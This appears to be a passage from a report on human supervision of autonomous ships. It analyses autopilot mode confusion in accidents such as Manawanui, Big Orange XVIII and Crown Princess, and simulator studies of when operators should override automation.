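In a 1950 experiment by Mackworth that Arholm cites, people watched a clock for occasional skipped seconds, and their performance fell sharply after half an hour. Cheng and colleagues set their longer monitoring period at 30 minutes because people probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30 minutes, so it ended about when the worst effects might begin. Oddly, when participants had 20 seconds to take control, half of those who had monitored for 30 minutes kept a good distance from both boats, while none of those who had monitored for five minutes did. With so few trials this may be chance, but it gives little evidence that the longer wait did harm.

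In real supervision, an operator whose ships needed help once a week would wait about 40 working hours between events, 80 times as long as a volunteer in the longer condition. Volunteers also know they are in an experiment, so they expect something to happen.

Arholm cites research by May, Molloy and Parasuraman, who found that people become worse at detecting failures as automation becomes more reliable. In a maritime study of 12 people by Pazouki and colleagues, all but one of the participants without specific training missed a failure that triggered no alarm. People in a simulator have little chance to develop the trust that comes from long reliability if the ship gets into trouble twice in an afternoon.

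The UK's chief marine accident investigator made a similar point about crewed ships, writing that "humans do not make good monitors" (quoted in Baird Maritime's *Battling boredom on the bridge and avoiding mishaps at sea*). People with too little to do find other things to do, and may be reluctant to use the functions that would alert them to trouble. Officers on real ships have switched off alarms or turned to paperwork, which the volunteers in Trondheim could not do.

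Other differences make the simulations harder than the real work. Volunteers have only a short time to learn the screens, while an operator with months of practice would know where to look, how each ship handles and which alerts are usually harmless. That familiarity would help the operator regain situation awareness faster after a routine alert, but could also lead them to dismiss an unusual one.

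Professional experience does not necessarily protect against over-reliance. Arholm describes a 1994 study by Riley in which pilots relied on automation more than students did, even though the task had nothing to do with flying. If ship officers do the same, experiments with students may underestimate the problem.

The findings about time, warnings and workload are the most likely to apply to real operations, because they concern what a person can do in the minute after a problem appears. An operator who needs more than 20 seconds when rested and expecting trouble is unlikely to need less on a quiet night shift in the sixth month. The finding that monitoring time has little effect applies only to the first half hour.

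Simulators can at least reproduce harder conditions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* recommends assessing remote operators with degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels and emergency handovers. To study months of routine, researchers will need ships in regular service. One candidate is the electric vessel *Marit*, which was built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew but, according to Krogness, still had two people on board in July 2026 who could take control if necessary. Researchers could send unannounced test alerts to an operator ashore over many months, and a late response would not endanger the ship because the people on board could step in.

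## Control transfers that fail or go unnoticed

An operator can be at the controls and aware of a reef ahead without actually steering the ship. The experiments on situation awareness mostly assumed that control transferred when the participant asked for it. In several accidents, control stayed with the autopilot or moved to a different console, and the crew spent the last minutes before the accident using controls that had no effect.

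Mode confusion is a mismatch between the control mode the operator believes is active and the one that is. A transfer can also fail without mode confusion if the operator never starts it. All the ships described here had crews on board, and none was autonomous.

### The turn that *Queen Jenuvia 2* missed

On the night of 19 November 2025, the South Korean car ferry *Queen Jenuvia 2* was nearing Mokpo from Jeju when it ran aground on an uninhabited island. All 267 people on board were rescued, 27 of them with minor injuries (Saudi Gazette, 2025). The approach to Mokpo is narrow and busy, and the crew should have been steering by hand. A coast guard official quoted in The Independent gave the preliminary explanation that the officer responsible for steering was looking at his phone and left the autopilot on, so the ship "missed the proper moment to change course".

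*Four crewmen charged with negligence following ferry grounding off Jangsan, South Korea* (Baird Maritime, 2025) reports that the ferry strayed nearly three kilometres off course. A ship making 20 knots covers that distance in about five minutes, so the error probably lasted minutes, whereas the *Royal Majesty* was off course for more than a day. As far as anyone has reported, the ferry's autopilot worked and held the heading somebody had set, and the controls would have shown correctly that it was on.

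It is harder to establish what the men on the bridge believed. Reuters' *South Korea Arrests Crew Members for Negligence After Ferry Runs Aground* (2025) reports that the coast guard suspected the first officer and another crew member of waiting too long to override the autopilot. That suggests they acted late, not that they thought they were already steering by hand. One of them did blame the steering at first, but sources differ on who. The Maritime Executive's *Officer Was Distracted on Cell Phone as Ferry Grounded Says Coast Guard* (2025) attributes the claim to the first officer, who then admitted reading the news on his phone. Saudi Gazette, citing the BBC, attributes it to the helmsman. Whoever made the claim withdrew it, so it is poor evidence that anyone mistook a working autopilot for a broken rudder at the time.

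All of this evidence comes from police questioning and coast guard briefings in the first days after the grounding. *Ferry grounding in South Korea's South Jeolla caused by crew negligence* (Lee, 2025) also reports that, by the crew's account to investigators, the navigator was on his phone while the autopilot was on. Such statements can support a criminal charge, but they explain little about why the bridge was run the way it was.

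Coast guard investigators later concluded that the captain had been absent from the bridge on more than 1,000 trips through the same waters since February 2024, according to Baird Maritime's *Ferry captain was absent from bridge on 1,000 trips through channel* (2025). He was the person best placed to notice a missed turn, and nothing had happened on those trips to make him change his habit.

Of the failures in this section, a missed takeover at a known place, such as the charted channel near Mokpo, is the easiest to prevent by design. B ZERO planned an advance call for areas unsuited to autonomous operation. A similar call near Mokpo would have started the handover with an alarm instead of leaving it to one man's attention. It would not help an operator who hears the alarm and takes the controls but wrongly thinks that this is enough.

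### A phone call on *Big Orange XVIII*

*Big Orange XVIII* was a 74-metre vessel that pumped chemicals into oil wells to improve their flow. Early on 8 June 2009, with 21 people on board, it was preparing to work at Ekofisk 2/4-X, one of a cluster of platforms connected by bridges in the Norwegian North Sea. The investigation report by Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, covers the next 15 minutes almost minute by minute.

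At 04:00 the captain took over from the second mate and switched from autopilot to manual steering. Two minutes later the telephone rang in the radio room next to the bridge. He switched the autopilot back on, talked for about 30 seconds and returned to the controls, but did not switch it off again.

At 04:11 the field's traffic centre, Ekofisk Radar, allowed the vessel into the safety zone that extends 500 metres around each platform. By then the second mate had completed the checklist for entering the zone and had ticked "Auto Pilot Off". At 04:13 the captain slowed down to turn the vessel and back it towards the platform, and noticed that it was not responding.

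The vessel had azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to steer the ship as well as propel it. Each thruster's lever controlled both its angle and its power. With the autopilot on, the thrusters stayed locked to the set course whatever the angle of the levers, but the levers still controlled power. When the captain turned both levers through 180 degrees and set full power to go astern, the thrusters drove the vessel ahead at full power.

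The vessel passed under a bridge between two structures and cleared *COSL Rigmar*, a rig with beds for up to 290 people, by an estimated 4 to 10 metres. It had slowed to between 6 and 7 knots by then, but the attempt to stop increased its speed, and at 04:17 it hit the unmanned platform Ekofisk 2/4-W at about 9.7 knots. Because collision energy rises with the square of speed, this roughly doubled the energy of the impact. Nobody was hurt, but the damage was so extensive that ConocoPhillips, the field's operator, gave up the platform and its wells.

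The captain told investigators that he had thought the steering had a technical fault and that he had activated the emergency steering. He reported over the radio, "We have lost power". Tests after the accident found no fault in the steering or the thrusters.

Organisations ashore repeated his explanation for hours. At 04:56 the rescue coordination centre told the regulator that a vessel had lost engine power and drifted under a platform. At 07:10, nearly three hours after the collision, ConocoPhillips reported that the vessel had lost its engines and then its bow thrusters, and had drifted into the platform at about 4.5 knots, less than half its real speed.

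Radar plots and position reports establish the vessel's track and speed. Nothing on board recorded the orders given at the control desk, so the account of how the captain used the levers relies on what he and the second mate said afterwards. Their account fits the track well, since a vessel that had really lost power would have slowed down.

### *Manawanui* and the reef

Fifteen years later, the crew of the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS *Manawanui* made almost the same mistake. The ship was surveying uncharted water off the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, on 5 October 2024, with 75 people on board. This time a voyage data recorder captured the orders, the thrusters' response and the voices on the bridge. The Court of Inquiry's report, which the New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF) published in 2025, includes a timeline to the second.

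| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns to 340 degrees, towards the reef, apparently under manual control. |
| 18:13:08 | The ship goes into autopilot. |
| 18:14:47 | The officer of the watch orders a turn to starboard. The thrusters do not follow. |
| 18:15:57 | He tells the supervising officer that there is no steering to starboard. |
| 18:16:43 | He orders both thrusters astern at 80% power. |
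| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%, with both thrusters still pushing ahead. |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrives and hears that the ship is at full astern and not stopping. |
| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots. |
| 18:18:23 | The officer of the watch reports that he has shut down the engines. |
| 18:19:58 | Somebody reports selecting the backup controls on both thrusters, with no response. |
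| 18:27:34 | Somebody asks whether to take the ship out of auto. |
| 18:27:40 | The autopilot goes off, and the crew regain control of the thrusters. |

The crew therefore lacked control of the ship for 3 minutes and 12 seconds before it grounded and for almost ten minutes afterwards. At about 18:15 the ship was roughly half a nautical mile from the reef and moving at about 6 knots. At that speed, the crew would have had about five minutes before it grounded, but they had only three because each increase in power drove the ship forward faster. The ship hit with about three times the energy it would have had at 6 knots. All 75 people survived, but the ship caught fire, capsized and sank.

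*Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (NZDF, 2024) reports the Court's interim finding that the crew took the lack of response for a failure of the thruster controls. The final report rejects the crew's diagnosis. Witnesses gave conflicting evidence about the cause, but the Court found no evidence of a loss of power or of a steering or control failure. A few seconds after control returned, the recorder picked up someone on the bridge saying "it was in auto and I didn't realise".

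The Court inferred the mode, and therefore the time of 18:13:08, from how the thrusters moved. In autopilot, the port thruster points straight fore and aft while the starboard thruster makes the corrections, and under manual control both respond to the levers. The inference is strong because the autopilot pattern ended when the crew switched the autopilot off.

That pattern could also have alerted the crew, as could the gap between the thruster angle they had ordered and the actual angle. Rear Admiral Garin Golding, the head of the navy, said that the person in control should have checked whether the screen on the control panel showed autopilot (RNZ, 2024). The information was therefore available on the bridge, as it had been on the *Royal Majesty*, but under pressure nobody looked for it.

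The two accidents differ in how the autopilot came to be on. The captain of *Big Orange XVIII* switched it on, was called away and forgot it was on. The crew of *Manawanui* had been switching in and out of autopilot all evening as they surveyed one line after another. According to the Court's reading of the recording, the ship changed between manual control and autopilot four times in the 11 minutes before the failed turn. With so many changes, an officer who remembers taking manual control may be remembering the previous turn.

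### When control is at another console

On a bridge with several control stations, the operator also has to know which one is active. In two American accidents, crews lost track of this even though no autopilot was involved.

The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was approaching Singapore on 21 August 2017 with one sailor handling both the steering and the engines. The commanding officer ordered that a second sailor, at the neighbouring console, take over the engines. In making the change, the crew also moved the steering to that console. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering, but the steering still worked and was controlled from the console beside him.

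The crew then tried to slow down. The controls for the two propeller shafts were not linked, so at first only the port shaft slowed, which swung the ship further to port and into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC*. The collision, which killed ten sailors, came about three minutes after the helmsman's report. The NTSB found that the steering had been in a backup manual mode that let crew at one station take control without the agreement of crew at the other. It blamed the navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It also found that the design of the touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely.

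In the other accident, the commuter ferry *Seastreak Wall Street* struck a pier in Manhattan on 9 January 2013, injuring 80 people, four of them seriously. The NTSB concluded that the captain lost control because he did not know that the propulsion system was in backup mode. He was close to the pier when he found out that the ferry was not responding, and had little time to react. The NTSB criticised the lights and sounds meant to indicate which mode was active and whether a transfer of control had succeeded.

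On *Big Orange XVIII* and *Manawanui*, pressing one button would have restored control. The *McCain*'s crew had a harder problem because control could have been at any of several stations, and people at more than one of them were trying to help. If operators at two stations can each take control without asking the other, they can keep taking it from each other while both are trying to help.

### Why a working ship seems broken

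On *Big Orange XVIII*, *Manawanui* and the *McCain*, the operator gave an order, the ship did not respond, and the operator concluded that something had failed. That conclusion seemed reasonable, because a jammed thruster and an engaged autopilot look much the same to someone whose lever has no effect.

The perceptual cycle, a model of decision-making published by the psychologist Ulric Neisser in 1976, helps to explain why people stay with such a conclusion. What people see triggers a schema, a mental template built from past experience. The schema guides what they do and where they look next, and the results either change or reinforce it. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues apply the model to the crash of a military drone during a training exercise in Wales in 2018, because its crew worked from a ground control station much as a ship's remote operators would.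 They did not study mode confusion on ships, but the model fits it well.

*Manawanui* had sailed a day late because of a defect in one of its azimuth thrusters, and just over a minute before the failed turn, the officer of the watch and the supervising officer had been discussing machinery breakdown drills. The defect and the conversation may have made thruster failure seem a likely explanation when the ship did not turn, although the Court does not say that either influenced the officers. The officer responded as he might to a weak or sluggish thruster, with a larger angle and more power. The ship sped up on its old heading, which looked like an even worse failure, and going full astern made it faster still. Each remedy seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the ship's response suggested that the autopilot was the cause.

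The captain of *Big Orange XVIII* ruled out the autopilot for a different reason. He correctly remembered switching it off himself at 04:00, as he was supposed to. But 13 minutes later it was no longer off, because of a half-minute interruption that must have seemed too trivial to remember.

A person who takes over in an emergency does not necessarily correct the previous person's mistake, because they usually start by asking what is wrong and the answer passes the mistake on. When *Manawanui*'s commanding officer arrived on the bridge, she asked whether the ship had steerage way, meaning enough movement through the water to steer. The officer of the watch told her that both engines were at full astern. She then treated the problem as a propulsion failure and asked a colleague who understood the system to get the propulsion back. The question that would have solved the problem came ten minutes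 later.

### Confirming control before looking for a fault

When a ship does not respond, the crew needs to find out whether their controls are connected to the thrusters or rudder before testing whether that machinery works. The usual test for a fault is to move a lever and see what happens, but if the autopilot has control, the thruster will not respond to the lever whether or not it is damaged. *Manawanui*'s crew tried the main controls, then the backup controls, and sent people to inspect the thruster compartment. Only the inspection could have revealed anything about the thrusters' condition. It found no damage, but the crew did not get the result until nearly five minutes after the grounding.

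Responding to a fault that does not exist can also do harm. Calling for full astern accelerated two ships towards what they were trying to avoid. Shutting down *Manawanui*'s engines stopped the thrust but also left the ship unable to back off. On *Big Orange XVIII* the crew pressed the emergency stop only after the collision. Pressing it four or five minutes earlier might have been the best choice available to a captain who did not know about the autopilot.

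Checking the mode first costs very little. Suppose that it takes five seconds to look at the mode and select manual control, and three minutes to work through the procedure for a steering fault. If *p* is the share of such emergencies in which the real cause is the wrong mode, starting with the mode saves time on average when

*p* × 180 seconds > (1 − *p*) × 5 seconds

This holds if *p* is more than about 3%. Nobody knows the true share, but checking the mode later would make sense only if it were very small. Including the damage from acting on the wrong diagnosis, which the calculation omits, would strengthen the case for checking the mode first.

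The New Zealand navy's procedure for a suspected azimuth thruster failure began with taking the ship "in hand", which means out of autopilot. This step would have fixed the actual fault, even though the crew wrongly believed the thrusters had failed, but the officers did not carry it out. The Court lists this omission alongside the decision to head towards land and the failure to disengage the autopilot.

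Selecting manual control is a good first step when one person is at a single control station. On a bridge with several stations, like the *McCain*'s, it could take control away from somebody who is using it properly, so the crew first have to establish aloud which station has the steering and which has the engines. The Norwegian Maritime Authority, in comments attached to Havtil's report, describes guidance for bridges with two navigators that would serve this purpose. The navigator who has control tells the other what he is doing and intends to do, and the other repeats it and checks that he agrees.

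These accidents also expose a gap in the timing condition for a safe handover. The maximum response time, T_MR, runs until the operator is at the controls, aware of the situation and ready to act. On *Manawanui* the officer of the watch met most of that description from the start, since he was standing at the controls and knew where the reef was. He nevertheless had no control for nearly 13 minutes after his first order. A designer who wants T_MR to predict whether the ship will be safe has to add the time it takes to make sure that control has passed:

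T_DL > T_MR + time to confirm control

With a clear signal, the operator can notice a failed transfer in a second or two. If the operator has to discover it from the ship's behaviour, this can take longer than the rest of the handover. The operator also has to allow the ship time to respond to an order before concluding that the order has had no effect.

### What training can fix

The Court of Inquiry gives training a great deal of weight, with good reason. *Manawanui*'s commanding officer and supervising officer did not hold the endorsement the navy required for the ship. The officer of the watch did, but the Court decided he had not been eligible for it because he had not completed the necessary courses. The supervising officer had not finished all the azimuth thruster training either. People who had practised the drill until it was automatic would have been more likely to take the ship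 out of autopilot in the first few seconds.

Other evidence in the same report suggests that this would not have been enough. An officer who had completed the thruster course and held a valid endorsement came to the bridge with the commanding officer. Another endorsed officer arrived after the grounding and took over the thruster controls. The autopilot stayed on for most of ten minutes with both men involved. They arrived during an emergency that others had already explained to them, a situation that is hard to reproduce in a classroom.

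The *Big Orange XVIII* case is also evidence against relying on instruction. In March 2004 the supply vessel *Far Symphony* had hit a drilling rig off Norway because its autopilot was on. The officer of the watch was convinced that he had switched it off, and he had not completed the checklist. Havtil criticises the management company of *Big Orange XVIII* for not building the lessons of the *Far Symphony* accident into its routines. Yet the second mate of *Big Orange XVIII* had a checklist that included the right item, and he ticked it. The autopilot had in fact been off between 04:00 and 04:02. At best, a tick shows which mode was on when the item was checked, and someone can change the mode afterwards.

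The second mate had joined the vessel five days earlier and was on his first trip with it. He was checking the work of his captain, who was at the controls. The Norwegian Maritime Authority recommends that the junior officer take the controls and the captain do the checking, since a young officer may find it difficult to point out a captain's mistake. Changing these roles may help more than another hour of instruction about the autopilot.

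After the final report, Golding said that ships in the New Zealand fleet have too little in common, so people constantly have to adapt to new procedures when they change ships (NZDF, *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa*, 2025). An officer may learn on one ship that moving the lever overrides the autopilot, then join another where it does not. Under stress, the officer is likely to revert to the older habit.

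A display can help an officer who has forgotten the control mode, but only if it attracts attention, because someone who believes the ship is in manual control has no reason to check it. A small word on a panel will confirm the mode to an officer who already suspects it, but may not help one who is watching a reef. On both *Big Orange XVIII* and *Manawanui*, the officer was moving the levers a long way while the autopilot was on, a combination that is almost never intentional. A control system has the information to detect this, and could treat it as a sign of confusion and sound an alarm that names the cause.

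It is unclear how far the displays were to blame on those two ships. Havtil's terms of reference excluded an analysis of how people, technology and organisation interacted, so its report contains little about what the captain could see from the controls. NZDF stated in 2024 that the Court had not identified any problem with the performance of *Manawanui*'s thruster controls, but they may still have displayed the mode poorly. The role of the design is less doubtful for the *McCain* and the *Seastreak Wall Street*, because the NTSB examined the design of both ships' controls and faulted it.

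Better displays would not prevent every collision between vessels and platforms either. According to Meland's *Vessel collision with 2/4 W*, the Norwegian regulator counted 26 collisions between visiting vessels and offshore installations from 2001 to 2011, and attributed them to poor organisation of work, inadequate training and faulty equipment. Because some of the equipment was faulty, a crew that always assumed the vessel was in the wrong mode would sometimes be mistaken too.

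### The same error from ashore

If a ship does not respond to an order, the thruster may have failed or the automation may still have control. An operator in a remote operations centre would also have to consider that the order may never have arrived. Because of the delay on the link, the operator has to wait before concluding anything, while the ship keeps moving.

In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) examined a design in which one navigator and one engineer ashore supervise three identical uncrewed ships. They warn that operators may struggle to override the automation and intervene correctly if designers did not consider such situations when planning the displays and controls. They drew on a workshop with industry experts and a fault-tree analysis, which traces the combinations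 of failures that could lead to a collision. They did not measure how often the dangers they identified would occur.

A navigator responsible for three ships must keep track of the mode each one is in. One ship may be under direct control while the other two steer themselves, and an order meant for the first could go to one of the others. Øie and colleagues recommend strict procedures on how many ships an operator may control manually at once, and training in when and how to take manual control.

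They also recommend a backup workstation in another location, or a portable device for essential control, in case the main centre fails. This is a sensible precaution against a power cut, but it adds another place from which the ship might be controlled. The sailors on the *McCain* were at neighbouring consoles and could have looked across to check which one had control. Two operators in different towns would depend on their screens to show which of them was steering the ship.

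## Operator interventions that cause incidents

An operator who successfully takes control can still make matters worse, either by creating a danger when the automation would have coped or by rightly overriding it and then steering wrongly. Clearer information about what the automation is doing may prevent the first error, while the second calls for practice in handling the ship. In 2006, the cruise ship *Crown Princess* heeled over off Florida less than a minute after an officer switched off its autopilot. The evidence fits the second kind of error better, although the accident initially looked like the first.

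### Why *Crown Princess* was swinging

The 289-metre ship had been in service for about a month when it left Port Canaveral for New York on the afternoon of 18 July 2006, with 4,545 people on board. The sea was calm. According to the NTSB's *Heeling Accident on M/V Crown Princess* (2008), the captain hoped to get ahead of a developing storm and told the chief engineer to go as fast as possible.

At 15:01 the crew switched from manual steering to the trackpilot, the autopilot in the integrated navigation system that combines the ship's radar, charts and steering, and set a heading of 100 degrees. Two minutes later the captain noticed the ship swinging to either side of that heading.

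Part of the reason was that the ship was making about 19 knots with only 5 to 8 metres of water under its keel. When a ship moves fast in shallow water, the water speeds up as it passes beneath the hull. This lowers the water level around the ship, which sinks closer to the bottom. The effect, called squat, grows roughly with the square of the speed. The rudders also become less effective and the steering less predictable, whether a person or an autopilot has control.

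Two trackpilot settings also mattered. "Rudder economy" has ten levels, which determine how far the heading may deviate before the system corrects it. Level 1 gives precise steering and is for calm seas. That day it was set to level 5, which the manual recommends for bad weather. The "rudder limit", which caps the rudder angle the trackpilot can use, was set to 5 degrees.

At 15:05 an alarm sounded because the trackpilot had reached this limit. "We're wandering all over the place," the captain said. The staff captain, his second in command, raised the limit to 10 degrees, but the alarm sounded again within a minute. The NTSB concluded that the staff captain should have corrected the rudder economy instead, because a higher limit allowed larger swings.

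The second officer told investigators he had offered to return to hand steering and the captain had declined, but they could not confirm this from the bridge recording. At 15:18, during a turn to port towards a new heading of 040 degrees, the captain gave the second officer the conn (responsibility for directing the ship's movements). The heading soon began to swing again, and the ship was already unstable when the captain and staff captain left the bridge at 15:22, with the second officer in charge.

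### The second officer at the wheel

At about 15:23 the ship was turning to starboard at 10 degrees a minute. It then swung to port at nearly 20 degrees a minute, and the rate-of-turn display showed bright red. The second officer said "instinct took over". At 15:24:05 he switched off the trackpilot and took the wheel himself because he was closer to it than either helmsman.

| Time | Wheel order | What else was happening |
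|---|---|---|
| 15:24:11 | Port 10° | The ship was already swinging to port. He later said that he had meant to turn to starboard. |
| 15:24:18 | Starboard 10° | The fourth officer warned him that the rudders were still at port 10°. |
| 15:24:26 | Port 30° | He had just replied that he was coming over to starboard. |
| 15:24:42 | Starboard 10° | The relief captain arrived and called for less speed. |
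| 15:24:45 | Starboard 30° | The rudders were still to port. |
| 15:24:49 | Port 35° | He ordered the propellers to stop. |
| 15:24:50 | Port 45° | The ship reached its greatest heel about seven seconds later. |
| 15:24:59 | Starboard 5° | The ship was still heeling steeply to starboard. |
| 15:25:00 | Midships | The captain ordered the engines stopped. |

The NTSB could not determine whether the first order was a slip or whether he had misread the situation. He then changed his orders faster than the rudders could follow, as they moved at only about 3 degrees a second. When he finally held the wheel to starboard, it was for only seven seconds, long enough for the rudders to move about 21 degrees. Starting from 30 degrees to port, they would not have reached the centre before he reversed the order.

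The ship's movements also misled the second officer. *Vessel Dynamics*, a presentation on the accident, explains that a rudder has two opposite effects on heel. When it goes to port, the force on it immediately tips the ship a little to port. The ship then begins to turn to port and slide sideways to starboard, which tips it to starboard more slowly but much more strongly. Each time he ordered port rudder, the heel to starboard increased more slowly for a moment, so the order seemed to help, but it tightened the turn that was causing the heel.

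At the worst point the ship was turning at 80 degrees a minute and heeling about 24 degrees to starboard. People fell, furniture slid across the decks, and a wave from a swimming pool knocked others over. Fourteen people had serious injuries and 284 had minor ones, but nobody died. The second officer's order to stop the propellers did not take effect at once, because the captain had earlier passed control of the engines to the engine room. The staff captain turned the wheel hard to starboard, and the ship was upright again by about 15:27.

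### Whether the trackpilot would have coped

For the next minute, passengers would probably have been safer if the second officer had not touched the controls. Under the trackpilot, the rate of turn had stayed below about 20 degrees a minute, a quarter of the later peak, and the trackpilot could use no more than 10 degrees of rudder. The U.S. Coast Guard explains in a safety alert that a proper rudder limit allows only small course changes even when the sensors report a large deviation. Switching to manual removed this limit, so the rudders could move up to 35 degrees either way.

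Leaving the trackpilot on for longer would have been risky. The rate of turn had been 9 degrees a minute at the first alarm and had since roughly doubled. After the accident, SAM Electronics commissioned a university study of how a large cruise ship steers in shallow water. The study found that heel and turn can reinforce each other, so that each correction needs more rudder and the swings gradually grow. It concluded that the autopilot could not have coped. Its results were for about 6.8 metres of water under the keel, but *Crown Princess* had 8.3 metres when the second officer intervened, so nobody can say how large the ship's swings would have become.

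SAM Electronics then added two optional warnings to the system, based on the water depth *d* in metres and the speed *v* in knots. The first sounds when shallow water begins to affect the ship, and the second when the effect becomes critical:

first warning: *d* < 0.085*v*²

second warning: *d* < 0.065*v*²

At 20 knots, these limits are 34 and 26 metres. *Crown Princess* was in about 17 metres of water, measured from the surface, so it was well inside the critical range. At that depth, the ship would have had to slow to about 16 knots to leave the critical range and to about 14 to avoid the first warning. The charted depths nearby were no more than 19 metres, so at full speed the ship would not soon have reached water deep enough to leave the critical range.

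The NTSB thought that a crew member who understood the situation would have held a steady course and reduced speed. It considered switching off the trackpilot part of a reasonable response to a possible steering failure. The *Crown Princess* accident is therefore not a clear case of wrong intervention under the 2018 classification. The NTSB named the second officer's wheel orders as the probable cause and listed the settings, the speed in shallow water, the captain's departure from the bridge and inadequate training as contributing factors.

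The board recommended mandatory courses in integrated navigation systems, but one member, Deborah Hersman, voted against this because all three officers had already taken the manufacturer's course, in 1997, 2002 and 2004. The courses had lasted three or four days, and many such courses did not require students to show they had mastered the system. Hersman's objection is persuasive, since another course of the same kind might have changed little. A course on settings would also have been of limited use to someone already at the wheel of a heeling ship. The board separately recommended practising emergency ship handling, which more directly addresses what the second officer did.

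### Seven navigators and 56 decisions

A single accident cannot show how often people intervene wrongly. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) reports a simulator test of this by researchers in Norway. Seven final-year deck officer students with at least two years at sea each supervised an autonomous ship in eight traffic scenarios. The researchers told them they were in a remote operations centre and responsible for eight ships, so that they would come to each situation out of the loop.

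In each scenario, the automation called the navigator to the simulated bridge of an 80-metre container ship and displayed its planned route on an electronic chart. The ship would start the manoeuvre one to two minutes later unless the navigator intervened. The navigators did not know that the researchers had drawn the routes in advance. The researchers based the traffic on real ferry crossings in a Norwegian fjord, and independent experts judged that half of the scenarios called for an intervention.

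The navigators failed to intervene when needed exactly as often as they intervened needlessly. In one scenario, five of the seven navigators overrode a sound plan. One navigator intervened in all but one scenario, overriding three of the four sound plans. Together, these results imply at least seven needless interventions, and therefore at least seven missed ones.

| Navigator's decision | Intervention needed (28 runs) | Intervention not needed (28 runs) |
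|---|---|---|
| Intervened | Correct: at most 21 (75%) | Needless: at least 7 (25%) |
| Did not intervene, or did so too late | Missed: at least 7 (25%) | Correct: at most 21 (75%) |

The navigators therefore made the right decision in at most three-quarters of the runs. The navigator who nearly always intervened caught all four poor plans, while another intervened only twice and so missed at least two.

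When a single ship crosses from starboard, a planned turn to starboard is easy to understand because it shows that the automation has detected the other ship and will give way. Five of the seven navigators said that the plans were much harder to follow when they involved more than one ship. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard and the automation seemed to be turning to port to pass ahead of both, but it planned to pass behind the first and then turn to port to leave more room for the second.

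The number of correct decisions per scenario ranged from two to seven out of seven. In the scenario with only two, five navigators overrode a sound plan, and a ferry gave way to a cruise ship although the collision regulations required the ferry to hold its course. Two of the five brought their ship dangerously close to another vessel. In interviews, it emerged that neither had noticed this, and both believed they had understood the situation and acted well.

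Not every error in the table was dangerous. Several navigators intervened needlessly because they agreed with the plan but wanted to carry it out sooner, and one intervention came after only 15 seconds. A button to start the planned manoeuvre at once might have prevented some of these interventions. Madsen and colleagues write that the poor plans would not have led to a collision, so navigators who failed to intervene accepted a worse manoeuvre. The experiment cannot provide an error rate for ordinary voyages because it tested seven navigators who were new to the system, in scenarios chosen for their difficulty.

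### When intervening is worth the risk

An operator who intervenes at the slightest doubt will miss few of the automation's errors but will often interfere with sound manoeuvres. One who hardly ever intervenes will do the reverse. If *p* is the probability that the automation is wrong, intervening is worthwhile when

*p* × harm avoided > (1 − *p*) × harm caused

The harm avoided is what the operator prevents if the automation is wrong. The harm caused is what the operator adds if the automation is right. Rearranging the condition gives the probability above which the operator should act:

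*p* > harm caused ÷ (harm avoided + harm caused)

Suppose a ferry is crossing ahead and the ship's automation plans to hold course. In this invented example, if nobody acts, the chance of a collision is 10% if the plan is wrong and practically zero if it is right. If an operator who has studied the traffic takes the helm, the chance is 2% either way, since people sometimes steer badly. Intervening therefore avoids 8 percentage points of risk if the plan is wrong and adds 2 if it is right, so it lowers the overall risk only when the chance that the plan is wrong exceeds 2 ÷ (8 + 2), or 20%.

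If the operator estimates *p* at 10%, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points and the expected harm is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, so the operator should leave the helm alone. At 30%, the expected benefit is 2.4 points and the expected harm is 1.4, so taking the helm is better than doing nothing.

The threshold also depends on what the operator does and how well prepared they are:

| Action | Collision risk if the automation is wrong | Collision risk if it is right | Better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds |
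|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 0% | – |
| Take the helm after studying the traffic | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Take the helm at once without a clear picture | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Slow down and keep watching | 5% | 0.5% | 9% |

An operator without a clear picture of the traffic should be more reluctant to steer, but a sudden alarm tends to make operators less reluctant. With these numbers, slowing down is the best choice when *p* is between 9% and about 33%. Slowing down was also the right action on *Crown Princess*, because the ship would have been easier to steer at lower speed, whether the trackpilot or the second officer had control. In a narrow strait, however, slowing down could leave a ship in another vessel's path.

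The operator can also wait to learn more, but they can prevent less harm as the ships get closer. If they wait too long, they may be unable to prevent a collision even if they are certain that the automation is wrong.

In the simulator, *p* averaged 50% because half the plans were poor. A ship in regular service would need far better automation. If only one plan in 100 were poor, 10,000 plans would include 100 poor ones and 9,900 good ones. Operators who judged 75% of each kind correctly, the most the navigators can have achieved, would correctly override 75 poor plans and needlessly override 2,475 good ones, or 33 needless interventions for each correct one. Real operators would probably learn to intervene less often, but they might then miss more of the rare poor plans.

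### How trust changes the decision

Operators do not know *p* and have to estimate it, partly from how much they trust the automation. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) measured over-trust from participants' behavior in a driving simulator. Participants watched video they believed came from a self-driving car and could intervene when they sensed danger. The researchers counted it as over-trust when participants left the car alone while it was performing worse than a human would. Under-trust is the opposite error, in which a person takes over from automation that is performing better than they would.

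An operator who over-trusts the automation estimates *p* too low. With the 20% threshold from the example, someone who puts *p* at 10% when it is 30% will fail to act. An operator who under-trusts the automation estimates *p* too high, and will take the helm needlessly if they put it at 30% when it is 10%. A wrong estimate changes the decision only if it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. An operator who believes *p* is 60% when it is 40% will still be right to take the helm.

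Trust calibration means matching the operator's trust to how well the automation performs. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* evaluates it by the same four outcomes used for the simulator results, and notes that poor calibration produces more misses and more false alarms. The same person can therefore trust the automation too much in difficult traffic and too little in easy traffic.

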